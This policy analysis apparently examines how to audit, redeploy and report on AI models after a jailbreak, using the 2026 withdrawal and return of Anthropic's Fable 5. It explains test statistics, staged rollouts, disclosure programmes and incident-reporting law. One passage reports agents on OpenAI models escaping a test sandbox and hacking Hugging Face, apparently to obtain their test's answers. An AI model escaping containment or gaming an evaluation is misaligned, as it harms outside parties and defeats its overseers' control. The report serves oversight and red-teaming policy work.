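A reader of the audit report should be able to work out what the testers could have missed. The report should therefore include:

- the exact configuration tested, the dates, and any difference from the one due for release;
- the target tasks, the definition of a universal jailbreak and the threshold for a successful answer;
- who the testers were, their connections to the developer, and their access, tools and hours;
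- every successful attack, with its grade, its success rate, the number of attempts and the safeguards it got past;
- which fixes somebody retested, who did it, and on which version;
- the effect on harmless requests, including those of the professions most affected;
- anything in the plan that nobody tested.

An audit report needs to identify the tested configuration by more than a product name. After OpenAI's August update, "GPT-5.6 Sol" meant one model in ChatGPT and an older one in Codex, so an audit of "Sol" could have referred to either.

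Recording which safeguards an attack got past shows how much protection was left. In OpenAI's biology tests of GPT-5.5, persistent experts could get the model itself to give prohibited answers, but the classifier identified the most serious jailbreaks. An audit should distinguish that result from an attack that no safeguard detected.

The developer should keep the working attacks in a restricted version of the audit report, available only to its own staff and any authority that needs to check them. Most of the other items can be public. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers agreed its safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If it had also published how many hours the researchers spent, what access they had and how many attacks succeeded, outsiders could have judged how much weight to give that verdict.

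## What audit results can justify

If an attack fails all 300 times that testers run it on a repaired model, the fix may be perfect, or the attack may still work occasionally and the testers didn't see it happen. Testers can use statistics to put an upper limit on how often the attack might still work, but the calculation depends on assumptions that don't hold for most real attackers.

### How much a clean result rules out

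Assume that every try has the same chance of success, *p*, and that the tries are independent. The chance that *n* tries all fail is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any value of *p* that would have given less than a 5% chance of such a clean result. The highest value they can't reject is the solution to:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so:

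*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 failures and no successes, the upper bound on the success rate is 3/300, or 1%.

Because attackers can retry, a low success rate per attempt can still give them a high chance of succeeding overall. At a rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

| Clean tries in the audit | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate |
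|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

If the true rate is at the upper bound, an attacker who makes as many tries as the testers did has a 95% chance of success. To show that an attacker with 100 tries has no more than a 5% chance, testers would need about 5,800 tries without a success. A developer can automate that many tries of a known technique but can't get that many original ideas from experts.

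### Attackers who learn from failure

Both calculations assume that the hundredth try is no more likely to succeed than the first, but competent attackers learn from each failure and change the prompt accordingly. Suppose a safeguard has a weakness that takes 299 failed tries to find and then works every time. Testers who stop after 250 tries will see no successes and calculate an upper bound of 1.2%, yet any attacker who continues to a 300th try will succeed.

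The figures can also be too pessimistic. If a classifier always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, an attacker gains nothing by sending that prompt 100 times instead of once.

For the same reason, a large number of attempts can be weaker evidence than it looks. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that a public bug bounty for Fable 5, with about 100,000 attempts, found no universal jailbreak. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.003% per attempt. But if the attempts were all variations on 100 basic ideas (an invented figure), 100 would be a more reasonable sample size, which gives a bound of 3%.

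Some tests let the attacker learn from failed attempts. Anthropic's automated attacker had up to 400 turns to complete a hacking task and could "rewind" whenever the safeguards blocked it. According to SC Media, it succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic said the tasks were mostly simple and that it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of its production system on more realistic ones.

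OpenAI measures how often its models withstand jailbreaks at different attacker budgets, which shows how quickly robustness falls as the budget grows. It warns that results are less stable at high budgets, because both the model and the automated grader have to be robust in every scenario.

### What measures of cost add

The number of expert hours needed to find a universal jailbreak includes the time spent learning from failures, and it can be compared with the time an attacker could spend. AISI needed six hours for GPT-5.5. Any criminal group with a similar specialist could spend that long, but a thousand hours would deter most of them.

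The rule of three also applies to hours of testing if testers find jailbreaks at a constant average rate. Testers in the Fable 5 bounty spent an estimated 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak, which is consistent with a rate as high as one per 333 hours of similar work. More skilled testers might need far less time to find one.

An estimate of the effort needed to find a jailbreak applies only to the first attacker. Once someone publishes a jailbreak that took 1,000 hours to find, others can copy it in minutes. The effort needed also falls as attack tools improve, so an estimate from January may be too high by June.

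### Five tests for redeployment

A developer or regulator could use any of these tests to decide whether a model should return:

1. The safeguards block the reported technique.
2. Testers find no universal jailbreak within a fixed amount of effort.
3. The repaired model is no riskier than the frozen baseline.
4. The repaired model is no riskier than models that are already available.
5. Someone independent accepts a written safety case.

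**Blocking the reported technique** is quick to check, and redeploying a model with a known, serious weakness would be hard to defend. But a model that passes this test may still have other weaknesses, and a developer can pass it by blocking nearly every related request, including harmless ones. The test also assumes the behaviour was worth blocking, but if a jailbreak unlocks only harmless answers, it may be more sensible to allow them.

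**A fixed search for universal jailbreaks** targets the most dangerous kind. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes such a test in its sample policy, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), for models that could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons. Before release, the developer must verify that red-teamers can't find a universal jailbreak in "thousands of hours" of work. For models with dangerous hacking ability, the policy requires identity checks, monitoring and "best-effort" filtering, but no such search.

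An audit's result depends heavily on who searches for jailbreaks. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of its GPT-5.6 testing, so requiring that AISI find none before redeployment could keep most leading models offline. A developer that chose weaker testers might pass easily. A test for universal jailbreaks also does not cover narrow ones, even those with severe consequences.

Comparing the new version with the frozen baseline fits the developer's choice after a rollback, which is whether to redeploy or keep users on the baseline. The same testers can attack both versions for the same amount of time, and nobody has to estimate the absolute risk. The drawback is that a poor baseline sets a low standard.

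METR's sample policy has a strict version of this comparison, based on the EU's safe reference models. The new model must create no new risk scenarios, be no more capable on relevant tests, and have no other known change that could materially raise the risk. A developer's newest model would usually fail on capability alone, however good its safeguards. To redeploy such a model, the developer would need a looser comparison that tests both models with their safeguards on.

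The comparison also takes a lot of data. Suppose an attack works in 3 of 300 tries on the baseline and 6 of 300 on the repaired model. The observed rate has doubled, but a standard significance test can't distinguish the increase from chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 1% to 2%, testers would need roughly 2,000 tries on each version, even with the fairly lenient significance threshold of 0.1 that OpenAI uses to compare its models' rates of disallowed content. A developer could therefore pass by testing too little. A better rule would set a maximum acceptable increase in advance and require enough data to rule out anything larger.

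**Comparing the model with others already available** helps show what a longer withdrawal would achieve. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, keeping the model offline mainly hurts its users. But the result depends on whether the comparison covers only the answers the jailbreak has produced or everything the model could do without safeguards. Like the baseline for severity grades, this standard becomes less strict as other models improve.

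**A safety case** is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can combine the other evidence with facts about monitoring and response times, and a reviewer can challenge its assumptions. METR's sample policy requires a safety case, approved by a governance board and an outside organisation, before a developer internally uses a model that could greatly speed up AI research. The review takes time, which may be hard to justify after a minor jailbreak. A persuasive argument can also be wrong, and a reviewer who relies on the developer for information or income may not question it hard enough.

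After any jailbreak serious enough to cause a withdrawal, the developer should at least test the reported technique again. In ordinary cases, comparing the model with the frozen baseline is probably the most useful additional test. If one successful attack could kill many people, the developer should also have to complete a long red-team search and get a safety case accepted.

### The return of Fable 5

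Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a government order prompted by Amazon's report of a jailbreak. On 26 June, the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. In *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Miller (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after a review. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

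Anthropic says that the retrained classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. But the retrained classifier also raises more false alarms in ordinary coding, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already found the model too restrictive at its first release.

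Fable 5 passed the test of blocking the reported technique, according to Anthropic's figures, but the company didn't say how many tries it had made. One successful jailbreak in 200 tries and 20 in 4,000 both give a block rate of 99.5%, but the true success rate could be just over 2% with the smaller test and only about 0.7% with the larger one. It's also unclear whether each wording fails 99% of the time or a few wordings always work, in which case one person could find one and share it. Neither possibility matters much if the answers that still get through are as harmless as Anthropic says.

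The search for universal jailbreaks is less conclusive. None was known on 30 June, and the bounty had found only two jailbreaks, each specific to one task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, dated 9 June, describes breaking the cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". But this evidence comes from before the fix. A retrained classifier can miss attacks that the old one caught, and Anthropic did not publish the number of testing hours for the new version.

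The natural baseline was Opus 4.8, which had stayed in service. The bug bounty company 0DIN provides some outside evidence in addition to Anthropic's automated attacks. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 91 jailbreaks known to 0DIN worked on Opus 4.8 and 11 worked on Fable 5. The 11 is a minimum because the withdrawal cut 0DIN's testing short. The counts also don't measure how much each jailbreak unlocked.

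Anthropic's automated attacks succeeded about ten times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Fable 5. If attackers made the same number of attempts on each model, Fable 5 would be safer as long as a successful jailbreak of it gave less than about ten times the uplift of one on Opus 4.8. That is very likely for Amazon's technique, since Opus 4.8 could do the same work. It is much less certain for a jailbreak that unlocked everything Mythos 5 can do. All these figures predate the fix, so the baseline test was probably met for the reported jailbreak but remains open for worse ones.

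Comparing a jailbreak's output with what other available models can produce gives a similar result. Anthropic says other companies' models could match what Amazon's technique produced, but not everything Mythos 5 can do. A jailbreak that unlocked all of Mythos 5's abilities would therefore fail this test.

Anthropic published no safety case for Fable 5's return. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, posted on X that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. So someone outside the company had accepted the evidence, but the public can't see the argument for redeployment or the standard used to judge it.

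CAISI's verdict that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong" doesn't show that the fix made the model safer. As Anthropic words it, the verdict also covers the old safeguards, which Amazon had bypassed. It does suggest that CAISI didn't consider the breach very serious.

The public also has only Anthropic's summary of CAISI's findings. According to the Hindustan Times article *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented a new executive order. The lack of a published assessment is therefore no reason to doubt Anthropic's summary, but it means outsiders can't check it.

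Redeployment was justified mainly because the jailbreak had unlocked so little. The published evidence would not have justified it after a jailbreak graded CJS-3 or CJS-4.

### What has been learned since

Fable 5 withstood FAR.AI's July test. That result is useful outside evidence, but the test used only one set of attacks and doesn't rule out a jailbreak that takes more resources.

On 1 September, Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.1. Its *System Card* (2026) states that any user may now ask the model to find vulnerabilities in source code, which is most of what Amazon's technique had got Fable 5 to do. Within three months of the withdrawal, Anthropic had decided that this behaviour didn't need blocking, even in a model with stronger hacking abilities.

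This supports the view that the June jailbreak was minor. It also shows that blocking the reported technique is a weak test of whether a model is ready to redeploy, since the technique mostly gave access to work that Anthropic later chose to allow. Other available models could already find many of the same flaws, so relaxing the rule is consistent with Anthropic's stated policy of blocking only vulnerability finding that gives attackers a real advantage. A sceptic could still argue that Anthropic had commercial reasons to relax it.

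The false alarms also seem to have been at least partly temporary. Fable 5.1's safeguards wrongly block fewer requests than Fable 5's did at launch, before the June classifier increased the false alarms. They still trigger more often than Opus 5's because Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the more capable model.

Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. If "critical" is the top level of Anthropic's own scale, it may still have found jailbreaks at the level below. The statement also concerns a different model with updated safeguards, so it can't show that the July version of Fable 5 was secure.

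### Returning in stages

A staged return limits the harm if the audit missed something. METR's sample policy suggests giving access to vetted users first and expanding it as monitoring results come in. A developer could use four stages:

| Who has access | What this stage can reveal | When to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and hired testers | Differences between the audited and live configurations | Past jailbreaks give the same results as in the audit |
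| Vetted customers | False alarms and broken products | False alarms stay below a limit set in advance |
| A small random share of the public, with strict usage limits and few tools | Attacks by real users | Monitoring has seen enough attacks, and none has succeeded seriously |
| Everyone | Rarer attacks | The developer relaxes the extra limits one at a time |

Trusted users can reveal false alarms within days, but they seldom attack the model, so this stage provides little evidence about jailbreaks. Members of the public do attack it, but not often. In the earlier example, where 1,000 of a service's 10 million daily requests are malicious, a random 1% of traffic would contain about ten malicious requests a day. If the safeguards miss 1% of those, the developer would need about a month of traffic, or 300 malicious requests, for a 95% chance that even one gets through, and it would still have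 to recognise the failure. Hired testers should therefore keep attacking the live service throughout the return.

Staged access was already common for the most capable models. In April, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of cybersecurity defenders and providers of critical software. According to the Center for AI Safety, OpenAI began previewing GPT-5.6 with a small group of trusted partners on 26 June, after the US government asked it to delay a wider release.

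The return of Anthropic's two models was only partly staged. A set of US organisations got Mythos 5 back five days before Fable 5 returned. But Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and relies on Anthropic's choice of users, so those five days showed little about Fable 5's new classifier. Fable 5 then returned to users worldwide on Anthropic's own services in one step, with the cloud companies to follow as soon as possible. Until 7 July, subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on it, but this looks like a pricing decision, since they could buy more afterwards. A general return was reasonable for a minor jailbreak, but after a serious one it would have exposed any remaining weakness to every attacker at once.

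### Monitoring, and when to roll back again

Closer monitoring has to include requests that the classifiers allowed, because a successful jailbreak is usually among them. Random checks often miss rare failures. If reviewers read a random sample of 3,000 allowed conversations and find nothing harmful, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the harmful rate at about 0.1%. On a service with 10 million conversations a day, that could be 10,000 harmful ones. Reviewers will learn more by concentrating on sensitive subjects, accounts with repeated blocks, and long tasks in which the model uses tools. Testers can also rerun the archive of past jailbreaks every day.

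The developer should write down the conditions for a second rollback before the model returns. A second withdrawal would embarrass everyone who approved the first return, so staff may otherwise keep looking for reasons to wait. Reasonable conditions include:

- testers confirm a new jailbreak above a set grade, and temporary restrictions don't stop it within a few hours;
- the old technique works much more often than it did in the audit;
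- investigators link serious harm to the returned model;
- the live configuration turns out to differ from the audited one in a way that weakens a safeguard;
- monitoring fails, and the developer can't restore it or restrict the affected features quickly.

The limit for the old technique should allow for chance variation. If the technique succeeds 1% of the time, 1,000 independent tests a day will produce ten successes on average, and some days will have 14 or 15. Twenty or more would occur by chance on fewer than one day in 200, so that many successes justifies an immediate investigation, and a rollback if a repeat test confirms the result.

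These conditions are of little use if the developer has already dismantled the baseline, so the developer should keep it ready, with enough servers to run it, until the returned model has been through all the stages. METR's sample policy also requires a new round of risk assessment after any such restriction or withdrawal, so a model that fails after its return would need another audit before being redeployed.

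## Who must be told, and who can order a withdrawal

The US government learned of the Fable 5 jailbreak because Amazon's chief executive mentioned it on a call about something else. The main reporting laws for AI incidents would probably not have required anyone to tell the government. In practice, where a report goes depends on which channels the developer chooses to open and which agreements the finder is willing to sign.

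### Where a finder can report a jailbreak

Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that gets help with biological weapons from models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Publishing it would alert all four companies at once, but it would also let anyone use the technique before the companies had a fix.

Anthropic and OpenAI run bug bounties for such findings. Researchers must apply to join Anthropic's programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Participants may tell outsiders that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's August 2026 article in AI Frontiers, OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. They think it is unclear whether a researcher who has signed either agreement may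 warn the other companies.

Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, which deal with ordinary security flaws such as ways into other users' accounts. Google relies on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried a thumbs-down button and a form for legal complaints, and found that neither lets a user describe a jailbreak technique rather than a single bad answer. SpaceXAI asks people to email its safety team. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent the team a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

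The researcher may also take a legal risk by testing at all. Trying to get harmful answers breaks the developers' usage policies, and the promises that protect security researchers from legal action may not cover jailbreaks.

Anthropic has a more open channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks. When it restored Fable 5, it began accepting reports of possible jailbreaks through HackerOne, a bug-reporting platform. Anyone can submit a report without an NDA, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for the reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the channel's openness to the pressure on Anthropic after the withdrawal, since they see no sign that the severity of the risk explains the difference. But there is also a practical reason to treat biology differently, because a software maker can fix a flaw that a jailbroken model reveals,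 while no similar fix can protect people from a leaked recipe for a biological weapon.

A researcher who won't sign an NDA can still try reporting a jailbreak by email. In a 2024 announcement, Anthropic invited anyone to send it safety problems with enough detail to replicate them. That gets the information to the company, but the researcher has no agreed date for a fix or for publication.

### Why developers want secrecy

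The best reason for an NDA is that attackers could use a published jailbreak before the developer fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this. Anthropic's agreement also protects its test questions and the details of its classifiers, which would help an attacker even after a fix.

Google gives a different reason for not running a disclosure programme for jailbreaks, which is that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The experiments on patching support both sides, because a developer can often block a reported technique quickly while other techniques still work. Each report is therefore likely to bring only modest progress, but that doesn't justify refusing reports.

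Google's point is a stronger argument against publication. A software company can usually fix a flaw permanently and then let the researcher describe it. But a patched jailbreak may work again after small changes, and the original may still work on other companies' models or on downloaded weights that nobody can update. A developer could therefore argue that full publication never becomes safe. For this reason, Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep complete prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. This seems a reasonable compromise, though even a general description may help a skilled attacker get started.

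Developers also have reasons to keep quiet. A serious jailbreak is embarrassing, and legal scholars have warned that a written record of a model's risks could help people sue its developer for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of liability may lead companies to ignore reports. They don't show that this has happened, and an overworked safety team would also explain SpaceXAI's silence.

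Strict secrecy can make a developer less safe if it drives away people who find jailbreaks. Users of the forum Hacker News criticised the NDA for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty, and one who worked in the area thought it was a lot to ask. Someone who refuses to sign may publish the jailbreak on X, which gives everyone the technique, or sell it, which leaves the developer unaware of it.

### The case for a clearinghouse

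Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, can already warn one another under an information-sharing agreement the Forum arranged. In the example, Anthropic could use the agreement to tell at least two of the other three companies about the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use it heavily and publish how much they use it.

In the longer run, they propose an independent clearinghouse, modelled on the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. The researcher's report would go through five steps:

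1. The clearinghouse checks the researcher's identity and accepts the report, at any time of year.
2. Specialists check the outputs and grade the jailbreak on a scale that all the leading developers helped to write.
3. The clearinghouse notifies every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and starts a limited embargo.
4. During the embargo, the companies work on fixes and can share them, for example by pooling training data for classifiers.
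5. When the embargo ends, the researcher can publish with credit and receives a bounty funded by the developers. The clearinghouse adds the case to public statistics on how often jailbreaks occur, how severe they are and how long each developer takes to fix them.

The time limit is the main difference from current NDAs. No company could suppress a finding, and each would know that slow fixes would appear in the statistics. Embargoes in older software practice lasted a few months. A clearinghouse might need different limits for different jailbreaks, because a patched classifier can be ready within days, while fixing a weakness in the main model may take far longer.

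The proposed clearinghouse has weaknesses. Its collection of working jailbreaks for every leading model would be an obvious target for theft. If it depends on developers for its bounties, it might hesitate to embarrass them, as hired red-teamers might. It also can't help with a developer that ignores it, unless a law or a large customer requires that developer to take part.

In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other US universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI vulnerabilities into CERT/CC's coordination process. The tool is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to respond.

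CNAS would give much of this work to the US government. In its proposal, CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) would receive reports, reproduce the jailbreaks, share the results across the government and authorise public disclosure. They would also meet developers every month to assess whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. The two bodies could combine reports with secret intelligence about who is using a technique. But some researchers, especially foreign ones, may not want to hand a working jailbreak to an intelligence agency that does its own hacking.

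### What developers must report by law

Neither the EU's rules nor the two state laws below generally require an incident report for a jailbreak that has caused no harm.

| Law | Is a harmless jailbreak a reportable incident? | Who receives incident reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | No, though it may require an updated safety report | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
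| California's SB 53 | No | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if an incident threatens lives |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | No | The state | 72 hours |

**The EU** has separate rules for AI systems and for the models behind them. Article 73 of the AI Act covers incidents involving high-risk systems, as the European Commission (2025) explains in draft guidelines. Article 55(1)(c) requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and the measures they take in response, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

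The Code of Practice gives developers a voluntary way to comply. Under the European Commission's Safety and Security chapter, a developer that follows the code has to send a first report within:

- two days, if its model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days, for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights;
- ten days, for a death;
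- fifteen days, for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

The reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The developer then has to update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

If criminals use a jailbroken model to break into a bank, the developer would probably have five days to report it. If a researcher demonstrates the same jailbreak on a test server, there is a danger but no breach. Under the chapter, a situation that could have become a serious incident is a "near miss", and developers provide data on near misses only as background to a report on an actual incident. The boundary isn't completely settled, and the law firm Latham & Watkins lists the criteria for reporting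 serious incidents among the code's open questions.

The AI Office could still learn of a jailbreak that has caused no harm, though more slowly, through the rule on updating a model's safety report when its original safety case may no longer hold. A universal jailbreak might well meet that condition, but a narrow one that unlocks little probably wouldn't.

The chapter also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should reduce the fear of liability. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm act legal, cautions that it is not yet clear whether this principle will hold in practice.

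**California's SB 53** (California Legislature, 2025), in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report four kinds of "critical safety incidents". Three require actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after people lose control of a model, or harm from a "catastrophic risk". The fourth is a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. In a jailbreak, the user deceives the model, so an ordinary jailbreak fits none of the four until it causes harm.

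Some harmful jailbreaks may not be reportable either. The definition of catastrophic risk, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, requires a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it covers cyberattacks only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight". A hacker who directs a jailbroken model step by step might therefore do enormous damage without causing a reportable incident.

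The definition excludes risks from information already public in a similar form, but only if that information is available from a source other than an AI model of this kind. Anthropic defended Fable 5 by showing that other models could find the same flaws. That comparison lowers a jailbreak's grade on Anthropic's own scale, but it wouldn't satisfy this exclusion.

A developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The 24-hour deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, so it doesn't require a warning about a jailbreak that nobody has yet used to cause harm.

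According to Counsel Stack's text of the reporting section, a report can be very short, with the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Members of the public can also report incidents. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, although the state can pass them to the federal government. The first yearly summary for legislators is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

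**New York's RAISE Act** takes effect the same day. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) finds that the act and Illinois's SB 315 both define critical safety incidents exactly as California does. A harmless jailbreak therefore isn't reportable in New York either. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office said developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred.

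### Whether the threshold should be lower

A break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 showed how much can fall outside these laws. Agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked the company, apparently to find the answers to their test. This was not a jailbreak, because OpenAI had switched off some safeguards itself, but it harmed an outside company. OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to tell the state. Arnold and Llerena are less certain, because the models may have deceived OpenAI, but they doubt that the incident met every part of the fourth definition.

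Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers the law strong. The governor had vetoed Wiener's earlier, broader bill, and Wiener then worked with him on one he would sign.

Arnold and Llerena argue that governments need reports before mass harm occurs, because they will know about such harm anyway once it happens. Their proposal would require developers to report unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or failed safeguards. To limit the work involved, a developer could send a simple notice first and the details after dealing with the problem.

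A duty to report every confirmed jailbreak would send officials too many trivial cases, particularly from developers with wide safety margins. A better rule might require a short notice for any jailbreak graded CJS-3 or above, whether or not anyone has used it. Developers grade the jailbreaks of their own models, so the rule would also need an outside check on the grades. If Anthropic's account of Amazon's finding is right, the rule would probably not have covered it.

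### The European Commission's powers

The Commission can act against a model without waiting for an incident. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that the Commission's own evaluation has identified, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores them.

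The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement, which includes requests for information, access to models and recalls. The Commission therefore could not yet use these powers when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June.

A developer may not have to report a jailbreak as an incident, even though the same jailbreak could lead the Commission to withdraw the model. The Commission could learn of the jailbreak from the press, a researcher or its own evaluation.

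Before making a request, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" in which the developer may offer its own remedies and present evidence, such as tests showing that weaker models can do the same work. This dialogue takes time, so if a jailbreak could cause serious harm within days, the Commission would have to move much faster than regulators usually do or rely on the developer to act first.

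### The US executive order of 2 June 2026

On 2 June, a week before Fable 5's release, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which took a voluntary approach. The order was published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Ten days after the signing, the US forced the model offline.

The order directs agencies to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners. The agencies had 60 days to set this up. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or approval for releasing AI models.

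Section 2(d) of the order creates a different kind of clearinghouse from the one Barton-Cooper and Gleave want. The treasury secretary had 30 days to form it, with voluntary help from AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. Its job is to find and confirm software flaws and coordinate patches. If a jailbroken model found a flaw in a widely used web server, the clearinghouse would handle the flaw, but the order assigns no agency to receive reports of the jailbreak itself.

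The order gives the government no new power to withdraw a model, but it leaves agencies' existing powers intact. The Commerce Department used one of those powers on 12 June.

### The export directive of 12 June 2026

Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Under US rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country can also count as an export. This is why the directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied within the United States, including to Anthropic's foreign employees.

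CNAS calls the directive the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model. The Commerce Department's general authority over exports comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but Anthropic's statement on the directive mentions only unspecified "national security authorities". That makes it harder to judge whether the government stayed within its powers.

The directive was also badly matched to a jailbreak. It restricted access by nationality, but a jailbreak works for anyone who knows it. The directive stopped the jailbreak only because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality. If it could have, it could have kept Fable 5 available to every American, including criminals, with the jailbreak still working.

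Anthropic had objected to the lack of written reasons and of a clear statutory process. The directive also seems to conflict with the spirit of the executive order, which disclaimed mandatory approval for new models. It probably doesn't conflict with the text, because the disclaimer applies only to the order's own section on releasing models.

Even a real emergency wouldn't excuse the lack of written reasons, which officials could have sent confidentially within a day or two. The government could argue that it had no better tool than the controls, since Congress hadn't passed a law for recalling AI models. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June but kept its power to impose similar ones on another model.

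### Anthropic's pledges to the government

On the same day, Anthropic promised the US government that when it identifies a significant jailbreak, it will investigate quickly, notify the appropriate officials, and share the new safeguards so that the government can test them. It also promised to send the government its misuse reports before publishing them, take part in the section 2(d) clearinghouse, and provide early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for government testing.

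These pledges go further than the incident laws because they cover jailbreaks that haven't caused harm. But they are voluntary, and Anthropic hasn't defined "significant" or set a deadline in hours or days. The company wants the government to make such rules binding on all leading developers equally.

If the pledges had been in place in early June, Anthropic might have told officials about Amazon's finding and given them Anthropic's evidence that weaker models could do the same. Officials would still have needed to test that evidence themselves. The pledges also let Anthropic decide which jailbreaks are significant, and a developer that expects a report to lead to a 90-minute deadline has a reason to classify few as significant. Officials could weaken that incentive by publishing in advance which grades of jailbreak would lead to a patch, a restriction or a withdrawal.
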